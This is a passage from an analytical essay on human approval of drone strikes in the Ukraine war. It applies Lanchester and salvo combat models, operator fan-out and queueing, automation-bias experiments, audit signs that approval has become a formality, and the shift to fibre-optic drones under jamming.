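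A reserve does matter to a side that is close to losing. If K = sN is the number of drones A can have acting at once, and K is no larger than B, then A needs K/2 + B²/(2K) drones to break even at equal quality. Against 100 enemy weapons, that is 125 drones if 50 can act at once, about 213 if 25 can, and 505 if only ten can. When operators are very scarce, halving their number roughly doubles the drones required.

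Raising s is hard if each drone needs separate attention. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, notes that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots working independently. It addresses this with more autonomy in the swarm and ready-made "plays" that an operator adapts and assigns to a whole group.

The enemy can also attack the operators. If B's fire falls on them instead of on the drones, and A has drones to spare, then dN/dt = −βB and the constant quantity is αsN² − βB². A's strength now depends on the square of the number of operators but only linearly on the span of control, so A must quadruple the span to make up for losing half its operators. An army that is losing operators can either have each one control more drones or protect them better, and protecting them may be cheaper.

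### Waiting lists

Approval also creates queues, which neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed cap captures. Suppose targets turn up at random and one person takes a minute on average to decide on each. By a standard result of queueing theory, if 30 targets arrive per hour, the average target waits two minutes for a decision, including the time the decision takes. At 54 per hour the wait is ten minutes, and at 59 it is an hour, by which time a target such as a truck has probably gone. A small increase in workload can therefore add more delay when the operator is nearly saturated than a large increase does when the operator has time to spare.

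*Battlespace/Information War (BAT/IW)* (Gaver and Jacobs, 2002) builds this effect into a model of missile and air strikes on an invading ground force. Sensors find vehicles and add them to a target list. Each vehicle stays on the list until a missile or aircraft is free to attack it or the sensors lose track of it. Gaver and Jacobs varied the delay before shooting, the quality of damage assessment and the matching of weapons to targets. Shortening the delay could destroy more vehicles than a comparable improvement in damage assessment or weapon matching, but it used more weapons per vehicle destroyed.

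That result supports the erosion argument only for an army with weapons to spare. The model also gives a reason to keep a careful check, because faulty damage assessment returned wrecks to the target list, which wasted weapons and delayed attacks on live targets. A person who takes a minute to remove a wreck or decoy from the list adds delay but also shortens the queue.

### Why simultaneous attacks are the hardest case

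Lanchester's equations treat fire as a steady stream of shots, each doing a little damage. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought this was wrong for missiles, because they arrive together, do great damage and can be shot down. According to U.S. Naval Institute's *punching combats equations* (1991), his student Jeffrey Cares stated as a law that salvoes are pulses of combat power, not a continuous process.

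Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, set out the equations for such an exchange. Let each ship fire n well-aimed missiles, shoot down d incoming ones and take h hits before it is out of action. If the two fleets have ships of the same quality and fire at the same time:

ships A loses = (nB − dA) / h

ships B loses = (nA − dB) / h

A result below zero counts as no losses, and no fleet can lose more ships than it has. In the general version, each side has its own values of n, d and h.

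The subtraction makes an operator limit far more damaging than it is under Lanchester's laws. Suppose each side has ten ships, and each ship fires ten missiles and can stop eight. Each fleet stops 80 of the 100 missiles fired at it, and 20 hit. Now suppose A's operators can handle only half of its launches and half of its interceptions in the time available. A stops only 40 missiles, so the hits on it triple to 60. It fires only 50, and B stops them all.

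Firing the other 50 missiles later does not make up for this if B has reloaded by then. Two waves of 50 score no hits, while a single wave of 100 would have scored 20.

In this example, A would need about 1.87 times as many ships as B to lose the same share of its fleet. In general, when f multiplies both n and d for side A, the number of ships A needs lies between the two Lanchester results. It is B/√f if neither side can intercept anything, and it rises to B/f as the ability to intercept approaches the ability to strike.

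The limit tightens when targets arrive close together. An operator who needs 30 seconds per decision can handle 120 targets spread over an hour, but only ten that arrive within five minutes. The enemy chooses the timing, which matters most in air defence, where the defender has to respond to whatever comes.

The attacker has more freedom because its commanders can spend an hour choosing 100 targets and then launch 100 missiles together. Having people choose the targets reduces the size of that salvo only if a person has to act again during the flight, or if the targets move before the missiles arrive.

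Hughes concluded that if A has twice as many ships as B, each of B's ships needs twice the striking power, defence and staying power to make the sides equal. He also concluded that battles become unstable as striking power grows relative to the ability to survive, so the stronger side can no longer count on winning. In such battles, a few seconds' delay could decide an engagement, but so could surprise or better scouting.

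### Which model fits drones

Davis argues that both models apply to drones, but under different conditions. Drones count as salvo weapons because they manoeuvre after launch, hit hard and can be shot down. Where both sides can find and strike each other, Davis applies Hughes's equations and advises forces to disperse. Lanchester's laws apply only after one side has suppressed the enemy's sensors and strike drones. That side's troops can then concentrate to take an objective, but must scatter again before the enemy recovers.

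The distinction is useful, but for operators, drones are not always salvo weapons. In Davis's example, a pilot flying one drone at a time can attack an approaching tank six times before it comes within firing range. Because the attacks come one after another, one person can choose the target each time, and the operator limit does no harm. The limit does matter when sixty drones must arrive together to overwhelm a defence. An assessment should therefore count the decisions that fall within the same few minutes, whatever the weapon is called.

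### What recent swarm simulations add

Lanchester's and Hughes's models both leave out movement. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and elsewhere have begun to simulate swarms drone by drone, so they can test whether the simple laws hold when weapons have to fly to their targets.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) reports more than two million simulations of three kinds of mission. In one, a swarm of armed defenders meets a swarm of armed attackers heading for a valuable target. The researchers varied the size of both swarms and the range and rate of fire of their weapons. The number of defenders needed rose in proportion to the number of attackers and to roughly the 0.6 power of the ratio of the attackers' rate of fire to the defenders'. Defenders who fire half as fast, for instance because each shot waits for approval,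 would therefore need about 1.5 times as many drones. This is close to the 1.41 times predicted by the square law and well below the 2 times predicted by the linear law.

Other variables mattered as much as the rate of fire. In one comparison, attackers with half the rate of fire but 1.5 times the range did almost as well. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm was in effect 10 to 100 times larger. With 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers won outright because they dodged and the defenders did not. An army slowed by human approval can thus compensate with range or evasion, at least in a simulation. Clark and colleagues stress that their exponents are specific to the models they studied.

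Better planning can also reduce the number of defenders needed. In a pursuit mission, a standard method of assigning targets used all ten available defenders, whereas an optimised plan needed five. The optimised plan may take too long to compute during a real attack.

*Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026) adds distance to the equations. The attackers fly along a line towards a target, past a fixed defence and a group of interceptor drones that turn and follow them. With equal effectiveness, the fixed defence alone let about 55 percent of the attackers through, and the interceptors alone about 10 percent. The interceptors did better because they stayed within range for longer. A defender who gains time this way also gains time for decisions, though the paper does not model decisions.

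A third group of models shows how counting destroyed units as active distorts results. *Modeling and Control of Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements* (Tsatsanifos, Clark and colleagues, 2021) compares several simplified models with the average of 200 random simulations, using 50 defenders against 50 attackers with the same rate of fire and 10 percent more range. One simplified model let destroyed defenders go on repelling attackers, and it greatly overestimated the chance that the protected target would survive. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) calls this error "ghost herding" and finds that it also leads to underestimating the number of defenders required. A model of piloted drones would make a similar mistake if it kept counting drones whose pilots had died.

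### Weapons that are used up by firing

The most serious fault of Lanchester's laws, when applied to this war, is that they assume weapons can fire repeatedly, which most FPV drones cannot do. An army with 1,000 single-use drones and a hit rate of 20 percent will score 200 hits whether it launches them in a week or in a month. Slow approval delays those hits but reduces their number only if targets escape in the meantime or the enemy destroys the drones on the ground.

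Over a longer period, the rate of hits depends on whichever resource is scarcer:

hits per month = p × the smaller of (drones delivered, sorties the operators can fly)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a brigade has 20 crews that can each fly five sorties a day, or 3,000 a month in total. If the brigade receives 2,500 drones a month, the crews can launch them all, and letting software choose the targets would add hits only if the software was more accurate than the crews. If deliveries rise to 6,000, half the drones go unused, and removing the operator limit could double the number of hits.

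A similar point applies when drones fight drones. Randow and colleagues found that single-use interceptors bring back the linear law if range is unlimited and there is no fixed defence. In their model an interceptor is lost only when it engages an attacker, so the same encounters cause both sides' losses. A limit on how many interceptors can act slows both sides' losses equally, so f cancels out of the exchange and the larger penalty, B/f, does not apply even though the linear law holds. Slow approval instead lets attackers get past while the interceptors wait, and leaves the defender with more interceptors at the end.

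### Terrain and supply

In both of Lanchester's laws, all of one force can fight all of the other at all times. On a real front line, hills, trees, bad weather and limited weapon range would keep many drones idle at any moment, even if no one had to approve their attacks. If only 40 percent of A's drones have a target in reach and the operators can handle half of all A's drones, requiring human approval does not reduce the number that can fight.

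The laws also leave out the enemy's replacements, which the earlier monthly balance of losses included. With R replacements a month and only a share f of A's weapons acting, aimed fire gives

dB/dt = R − fαA

The enemy shrinks only if f is greater than R/αA. Suppose A could destroy 1,500 weapons a month with no delay, and the enemy replaces 1,000. At f = 0.75, A destroys 1,125 and the enemy slowly shrinks. At f = 0.5, A destroys 750 and the enemy grows. A moderate delay can therefore decide whether A is winning or losing a war of attrition, but only if A is already close to the threshold. If the enemy replaced only 200 a month, A would still be ahead at f = 0.25.

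### Tests against real battles

Historians have reconstructed daily strengths and losses for two large battles of the Second World War, Kursk (1943) and the Ardennes (1944–45). These records allow a much better test of Lanchester's laws than totals from the start and end of a battle, and the laws fit the daily data poorly.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted the data particularly well, and neither was consistently better than the other. A logarithmic version, in which a side's losses depend on its own size, did no better. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the square nor the linear law fitted the full campaign, although an earlier analysis of ten days of it had favoured the linear law. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign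 Data Bases* (2019) says of the tests on both battles that "they failed."

Some researchers have tried to improve the equations' fit by adding variables. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, added one for tactical conditions and another for the time when conditions shifted. The closer fit is weak support for the equations, since almost any formula fits a few weeks of data better with more variables to adjust.

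Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report an example from Kursk. In an earlier study, the linear law accounted for 62 percent of the variation in daily losses and the square law for 29 percent. When the researchers divided the battle into four phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawal, every version accounted for about 80 percent. So did a model that used only the average losses in each phase and ignored troop numbers. The troops' activity explained their losses better than their numbers did.

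The same paper contains the best historical evidence for putting f in the equations. Pincombe and colleagues compared the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day with the number of German soldiers in the battle, and found that the two were unrelated for most of the battle. After adjusting for the number of Soviet soldiers present, they found that Soviet losses closely followed German ammunition use (a correlation of 0.89). Headcount was therefore a poor measure of German fire, and a count of drones in store is probably a poor measure of drone fire for the same reason.

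Naval models have a somewhat better record. Hughes describes a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall that tested simple equations on historical sea battles. The equations reproduced the results when Beall supplied the historical details of which ships fought, when they opened fire, what they aimed at and how often they hit. Without that information, the equations could predict nothing, and Hughes thought a more detailed model would do no better.

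### Results to keep and results to discard

The multiples of 1.41 and 2 are unreliable as forecasts because they assume reusable weapons, unlimited targets, no replacements and an enemy who wastes fire on drones that are waiting for orders. The model also guarantees that the side with human approval loses at equal numbers, because its equations include only numbers and rates of destruction, and human approval slows that side's rate.

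Three results do not depend on the form of the equations. First, delay and inaccuracy are interchangeable, so any loss of accuracy from removing a person counts against the speed gained. Second, once operators are the bottleneck, increasing their span of control raises enemy losses but adding drones does not. Third, the limit on operator capacity matters most when many decisions fall within a few minutes, because the attack can end before operators work through the queue.

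Showing that attrition penalises human control in a particular army requires evidence that drones went unused for lack of a pilot, or that targets escaped while someone waited for approval. It is not enough that drones outnumber pilots. If crews are waiting for drones, as they were in many Ukrainian brigades in 2025, the army would gain very little by taking the person out of the decision.

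## Find the point at which supervision stops being real

An army that is short of pilots can launch more attacks if each pilot supervises more drones. But each added drone leaves the pilot less time for each decision, until the pilot merely confirms what the software proposes. The number of drones at which this happens depends on how often each drone needs a decision and how long a proper decision takes.

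### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers estimate the span of control with a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction effort is roughly the time the operator spends on the robot when it needs attention.

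fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for two minutes and then needs a 20-second decision. While it flies, the operator has time for six decisions about other drones, so one person can supervise seven. If the drone can fly alone for only 30 seconds, fan-out falls to 2.5, so in practice one person can supervise two.

Seven drones would fully occupy the operator even if their requests never overlapped. If requests arrive at random, some have to wait. A standard queueing calculation, in which flight and decision times vary randomly around their averages, gives about 52 seconds to settle a request from one of seven drones, including 32 seconds of waiting. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 350 metres during that wait. With four drones, the total time per request falls to 31 seconds.

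Fan-out estimates also tend to be too high. Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If that turns a 20-second decision into a 30-second one, the operator can handle five drones instead of seven. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimated how many robots people could handle, partly because operators misjudge how long a robot can manage by itself.

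For weapons the formula has a more serious flaw. Neglect time measures how long a machine stays effective, which may be much longer than a person can responsibly leave it alone. A drone that chooses and attacks its own targets may need no attention at all, so the formula would give one operator an enormous span of control over weapons that nobody controls. An assessor should instead count the time until the next decision that a person has to make, and then work out how long that decision can last:

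longest decision = time alone / (drones − 1)

| Drones per operator | Longest decision if each drone flies alone for 2 minutes | If each flies alone for 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 7 | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 13 | 10 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 25 | 5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 41 | 3 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

An army can have each operator supervise more drones by using drones that need fewer decisions or by having operators think less about each decision. The number of drones per operator does not distinguish between the two.

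### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET to develop swarms of small drones and ground robots for fighting in towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of one team's commanders at the programme's final exercise in November 2021. Two people took turns commanding the swarm through a virtual-reality headset. On the main test days it had 81 to 93 physical robots and at least 30 simulated ones.

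Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload estimate every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, about 3 percent of 12,181 estimates crossed the threshold for overload. The share rose to 16 percent during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible.

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a firm yes. Their evidence supports that answer for moving a swarm around a town, at least with expert commanders and a support crew. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and other people changed batteries and watched for accidents. The eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so the researchers estimated the commanders' visual workload from an existing model instead of measuring it.

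The exercise is much weaker evidence about supervising attacks, because the commander did not have to judge targets. Printed tags that a camera could easily read stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot that read a tag looked up its meaning and responded. In comments published by DroneDJ, a drone news site, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments, and said nobody could drive so many vehicles individually. Much of the overload the researchers describe came from managing traffic, such as freeing blocked robots and working out which ones were out of action.

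*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a second team at the same exercise, which aimed to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles. This team also relied on group manoeuvres.

### What the person would still decide

Serhiy Kupriienko, chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that sells AI software for managing drones, makes a similar claim. *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024) reports his view that managing 10 to 20 drones is nearly impossible without automation, but that AI makes it possible to manage hundreds. In Swarmer's system, each drone plans its own actions and anticipates what the others will do.

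With software like this, one person could still set the objective, the area and the type of target, and decide when to start and call the drones back. An operator who needs 20 seconds per decision could also choose a target for each of 100 drones over a long mission. But if all 100 find a target within the same five minutes, the operator has time to decide on only 15. The other 85 must wait, come back or attack without the operator's decision.

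What happens to those 85 depends on whether the operator is in the loop or on it. *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a review for Australia's defence science agency, warns that too many requests can overwhelm an operator in the loop, while one on the loop may trust the software too much and stop checking. Overload delays attacks when the operator is in the loop, but when the operator is on the loop, the attacks go ahead without anyone having reviewed them.

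Giving the operator too little to do can also weaken supervision. Wang and Kosowski note that people perform best at a moderate workload and worse when they are bored or overloaded. An operator who watches a swarm for hours and almost never has to act may miss an attack that needs to be stopped.

### Do soldiers defer to the machine?

Having plenty of time doesn't help if the operator accepts whatever the machine recommends. Two recent experiments with military participants found less of this automation bias than critics of military AI often assume.

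*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice that could be wrong, attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated young people who had taken the same test for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

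On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians.

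*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested conditions closer to real targeting. The researchers had 2,015 Israeli military personnel use a replica of a military system that recommends targets, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage, according to a summary by one of the researchers in Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. More detailed information eliminated the difference by making participants more receptive to the AI's proposals, which is an improvement only when the proposals are right.

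The cadets made ten decisions each, and nobody in either study could die as a result, so neither experiment resembles the end of a long shift at the front. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A targeting system that is nearly always right may therefore be harder to supervise than a less reliable one.

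The evidence from actual war is disputed. CIGI's *AI at War* relays a journalistic investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By that account, officers often approved its targets in under 20 seconds despite a reported error rate of 10 percent. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the decisive judgment, and testing individual operators for bias would not reveal the problem.

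Operators can also cause deaths by trusting a system too little. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

### Fewer pilots, more drones for each

In Ukraine, the pressure to increase the span of control comes largely from losses. Russia founded Rubicon, an elite drone centre, in August 2024, partly in response to Ukraine's drone units, according to FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that some Rubicon teams attack FPV drones, others attack reconnaissance drones, and radio specialists help locate the operators. A Ukrainian operator explained in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) that Russia targets pilots because, unlike drones, they are not easy to replace.

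Rubicon is part of a larger effort, which the Kyiv Independent describes as a state-backed Russian system that trains pilots and specialises in hunting Ukrainian operators and their support networks. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that early in 2026, Russian forces near Kostyantynivka prioritised attacks on supply lines over ground combat, and that hunting operators was part of that campaign. But Rubicon's rapid growth has lowered the quality of its recruits, according to FPRI.

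Ukraine cannot easily replace the pilots it loses, because new ones need months to become proficient and recruits are scarce. The Cipher Brief reports that when Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he said 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation.

Suppose a brigade has 20 pilots who each fly one drone, and it loses 14 of the pilots in a week, about the share that the worst-hit Ukrainian brigade reported. To keep 20 drones in the air, the six remaining pilots have to supervise an average of 3.3 each. If each decision takes 20 seconds, they can do this comfortably when a drone can fly alone for two minutes. If a drone needs attention after 30 seconds, they can keep up only by cutting each decision to about 13 seconds.

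Fatigue makes this worse, though it is hard to say by how much. The Cipher Brief describes analysts and commanders as exhausted but gives no hours or error rates. If fatigue added 10 seconds to each 20-second decision, fan-out would fall from 2.5 to 2 for the more demanding drone and from 7 to 5 for the less demanding one.

Fedorov's answer to Rubicon, in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, is to first let operators fly drones at the front from any city in the country, with autonomy to follow eventually. Remote piloting would protect pilots while leaving the choice of target with them. It could also let pilots in quiet sectors help those in busy ones, so that each person handles fewer drones at the worst moments. The hunt for operators is therefore a good reason to move them, but it justifies replacing them only if long-distance links are unworkable or there are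 too few pilots even at a safe distance.

### Is the human in the loop an illusion?

In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, calls the idea of human oversight "a nonsensical argument" because the speed and authority of AI put operators under systematic pressure to defer. Everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and is right, but nothing changes when an operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

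An operator who wrongly agrees with the system can point out that everybody trusted it, but one who wrongly refuses has let a target escape and takes the blame alone. Ukraine's points scheme adds to the pressure to agree, since a unit earns nothing for sparing a doubtful target.

But the army decides how strong this pressure is. Commanders can limit the number of drones per operator, make sure operators see the evidence, protect those who refuse, and measure whether these protections work. The two experiments count against the idea that people inevitably defer, although the participants risked nothing by refusing. Hoskins also says that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible". That may be true, but a prediction about what armies will choose does not show that real supervision is impossible.

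A large number of targets does not by itself prevent meaningful review either. Ukraine's Avengers software can flag 12,000 assets in a week. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 1,000 hours, or 25 analysts working 40 hours a week. At 20 seconds each, two analysts could review them all. Twenty-five analysts is a small number for an army of Ukraine's size, even with a shortage of soldiers, and many flagged assets will never become strike targets.

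Software also frees staff who could do this checking. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a cell that needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An army can use the freed staff to examine targets more carefully or to attack more targets.

Shereshevsky considers the second possibility the greater danger, though the argument is theoretical. If human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day, an army can cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. Carefully approving each target would not prevent this, because the person approving one strike does not decide how many strikes the army carries out.

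### Signs that approval has become a formality

Most of the evidence an inspector needs is in the system's logs, starting with the time between a recommendation and its approval. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* draws on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. From this evidence, ARI proposes a five-second minimum before an attack. Driving is a loose comparison, and judging whether an attack is lawful takes longer than seeing what is on a screen, so three seconds is better treated as a floor below which approval almost certainly involves no real supervision.

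The average decision time can hide rushed decisions. If operators take 25 seconds per decision in a quiet hour and four in a busy one, the length of the queue determines how much thought they give each target. It is also a bad sign if operators approve a strike on a truck beside a house as quickly as one on a tank in an open field.

The refusal rate shows whether the person ever changes the outcome. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning, and auditing how often people overrule the machine. The rate also puts a ceiling on how many errors the operators can be catching:

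share of errors caught ≤ refusal rate / error rate

If 5 percent of the software's proposals are wrong and operators refuse only 0.5 percent of all proposals, they approve at least nine in ten of the wrong ones. A short run of approvals is weak evidence of a low refusal rate, because an operator who normally refuses one proposal in ten still has a 12 percent chance of approving 20 in a row. If a unit approves 1,000 in a row, its true refusal rate is almost certainly below 0.5 percent.

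A low refusal rate may mean that the software is good, and a high one may mean that operators distrust everything it proposes. To test whether operators can tell right proposals from wrong ones, an army can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the queue, with no weapon attached, and count how many proposals of each kind they refuse.

The third thing to check is what the operator sees beyond the machine's label. An article in War on the Rocks describes systems that filter out the alternatives and present a single "best" target, so the commander never learns that there were other options. An operator who sees only the word "tank" and a confidence score can refuse only by guessing. To make a real decision, the operator needs information that could contradict the label, such as the camera picture, the age of the information, other possible identifications and any sign of civilians nearby.

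Adding explanations is not enough. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, and the most effective designs made people verify the machine's answer for themselves. An interface can do this by asking operators to make their own identification before showing them the software's. The cadets had to answer first, which may partly explain why so few of them followed bad advice.

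Inspectors should also find out what happened after each refusal. If a superior regularly approves the same strike minutes later without new information, or if operators who refuse often lose their posts, operators have no real authority to refuse.

Asking operators whether they are coping is a poor substitute for these records. At one point during the OFFSET visitors' day, the commander rated the workload at 39 out of 100, while the algorithm put it at 61, just above the threshold for overload. Stress and fatigue probably inflated the algorithm's figure, but the commander was also trying to work out how many robots were still active.

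## Compare the ways of keeping a person connected under jamming

Even a rested operator with a single drone and plenty of time cannot choose a target if the video feed fails before the drone arrives. In the worked cost example, a hit on a human-chosen target cost $8,000 when jamming broke the link too early, more than four times the price with machine selection. That figure assumes the army keeps using ordinary radio, which neither army in Ukraine has done.

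### How jamming and its answers developed

In 2022 and 2023, most Russian FPV drones flew by radio and most heavier attack drones navigated by satellite, so Ukraine could jam both. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* describes the cottage industry of Ukrainian jammer makers that sprang up in response. Pilots on both sides looked for frequencies the jammers didn't cover, and relay drones carried their signals further.

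Russia began flying some FPV drones on fibre-optic cable in 2023, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026). Russia's large-scale use of these drones in 2024 surprised Ukraine, Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports. In the spring of 2025, the Rubicon drone centre used fibre-optic drones in Russia's Kursk region to damage or destroy hundreds of Ukrainian vehicles within weeks. The Ukrainian troops there ran short of supplies and retreated.

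Ukraine then bought cable drones in large numbers, and in 2026 it greatly expanded its use of satellite-controlled strike drones. Both sides had worked on terminal guidance since 2023, but it became common only after cable drones had.

### Frequencies and relays

Changing frequency restores the pilot's control until a jammer covers the new frequency. It needs little extra equipment, but it can fail at any point in the flight. In *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), an announcement on a day honouring jamming specialists, Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps says it suppresses up to 95 percent of enemy drones. Jajcay's team lost only about a third of its sorties to jamming, so 95 percent is probably a best case for the jammers. If that rate were typical, $700 radio sorties would cost $14,000 per hit even if every surviving drone struck its target.

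A relay is a second aircraft that passes signals between the pilot and the weapon when the weapon is too far away or behind a hill. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a regiment that pairs two of its strike drones with reconnaissance drones, which find targets and repeat the signal. According to ISW, Russian developers have used cable drones as repeaters to extend the reach of other drones to as much as 60 kilometres. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) also reports growing use of larger drones to carry FPVs part of the way.

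In a mesh network, every drone relays signals for the others. A jammer has to block all of them to break the network, which is possible but hard. Russia turned to mesh radio for its long-range drones and buys the modems from China.

With relays, a person can still choose a target and call off an attack, but relays require extra aircraft. Losing one relay can also cut off every weapon that depends on it.

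### Fibre-optic cable

A cable drone unwinds a spool of hair-thin glass fiber as it flies. Video and commands travel through the fiber, so there is no radio signal to jam. The Kyiv Independent notes that these drones made the expensive jammers of 2024 useless, along with the radio detectors that had warned soldiers of approaching FPVs. Cable also works behind terrain that blocks radio, as TWZ points out, and inside buildings.

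Cable preserves the most human control of all the methods. The pilot has a clear picture up to the target and can still turn the drone away if a civilian appears or a soldier tries to surrender. The video reaches the pilot's station before the drone explodes, so investigators can have a record of the final seconds, when a radio pilot often loses the picture.

Under heavy jamming, both armies bought a great many cable-guided drones, which a person steers all the way to impact. Cable is therefore the main counterexample to the erosion argument, in which jamming pushes armies toward machine selection of targets. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a study by a Washington research institute, describes this as a deliberate choice, made because guidance software was immature while cable was simple and ready to produce in quantity.

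In Ukraine's National Guard, which fights at the front alongside the army, cable drones make up 70 percent of the drones used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. The Guard is a large force, and its commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, wrote in Укрінформ's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026) that its drone crews had hit more than 316,000 targets since the full-scale invasion.

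But the 70 percent is a share of drones used, not of hits, and it covers only one force. In January 2026 an officer told Ukrainska Pravda that cable drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. Russian use is uneven too. A Ukrainian analyst quoted by Euromaidan Press estimated that cable drones made up 60 percent of Russian FPVs in certain key sectors, but UNITED24 Media reported a share of only 20 to 30 percent in one unit's area near Kharkiv in October 2025.

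Deliveries confirm that use has grown. Ukraine's Defence Ministry bought 374,000 cable drones in 2025, or about 31,000 a month. By April, its deliveries for 2026 had already passed 92 percent of the 2025 total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is at least 86,000 a month. At this pace Ukraine's forces would receive about a million in a year, roughly 15 percent of the seven million drones of all types that Matlack and Gill expect the country to build in 2026.

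### What limits the cable

Most units fly cable drones 15 to 25 kilometres, though some teams reach 40 or 50. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, and a longer one leaves less room for explosive or batteries. Kyiv Post's *Drone War, Up Close* notes that the extra weight shortens battery life. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the bulky canister also makes the drone easy to spot. Another drone can sever the cable by crossing its path (Euromaidan Press, 2025), so some systems carry a backup radio in case the cable is cut.

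Quality has also been a problem. Russia orders ready-wound spools from China, while Ukrainian firms had to learn to wind their own, and the results vary from batch to batch. One Ukrainian crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that a vehicle had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective, and the price of a cable drone does not include that risk. Operators also had to carry three to five different control stations, because each manufacturer built its own, until the ministry introduced a common one.

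The most serious limit is now the price of fibre. It rose from about $4–5 per kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30 in early 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. In November it was still close to $30, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Daily News' *росія активно закуповує китайське оптоволокно на тлі дефіциту матеріалу для дронів* (2026). AI data centres use the same bend-resistant fibre as drones (DroneXL, 2026), so drone units compete for it with some of the world's richest companies.

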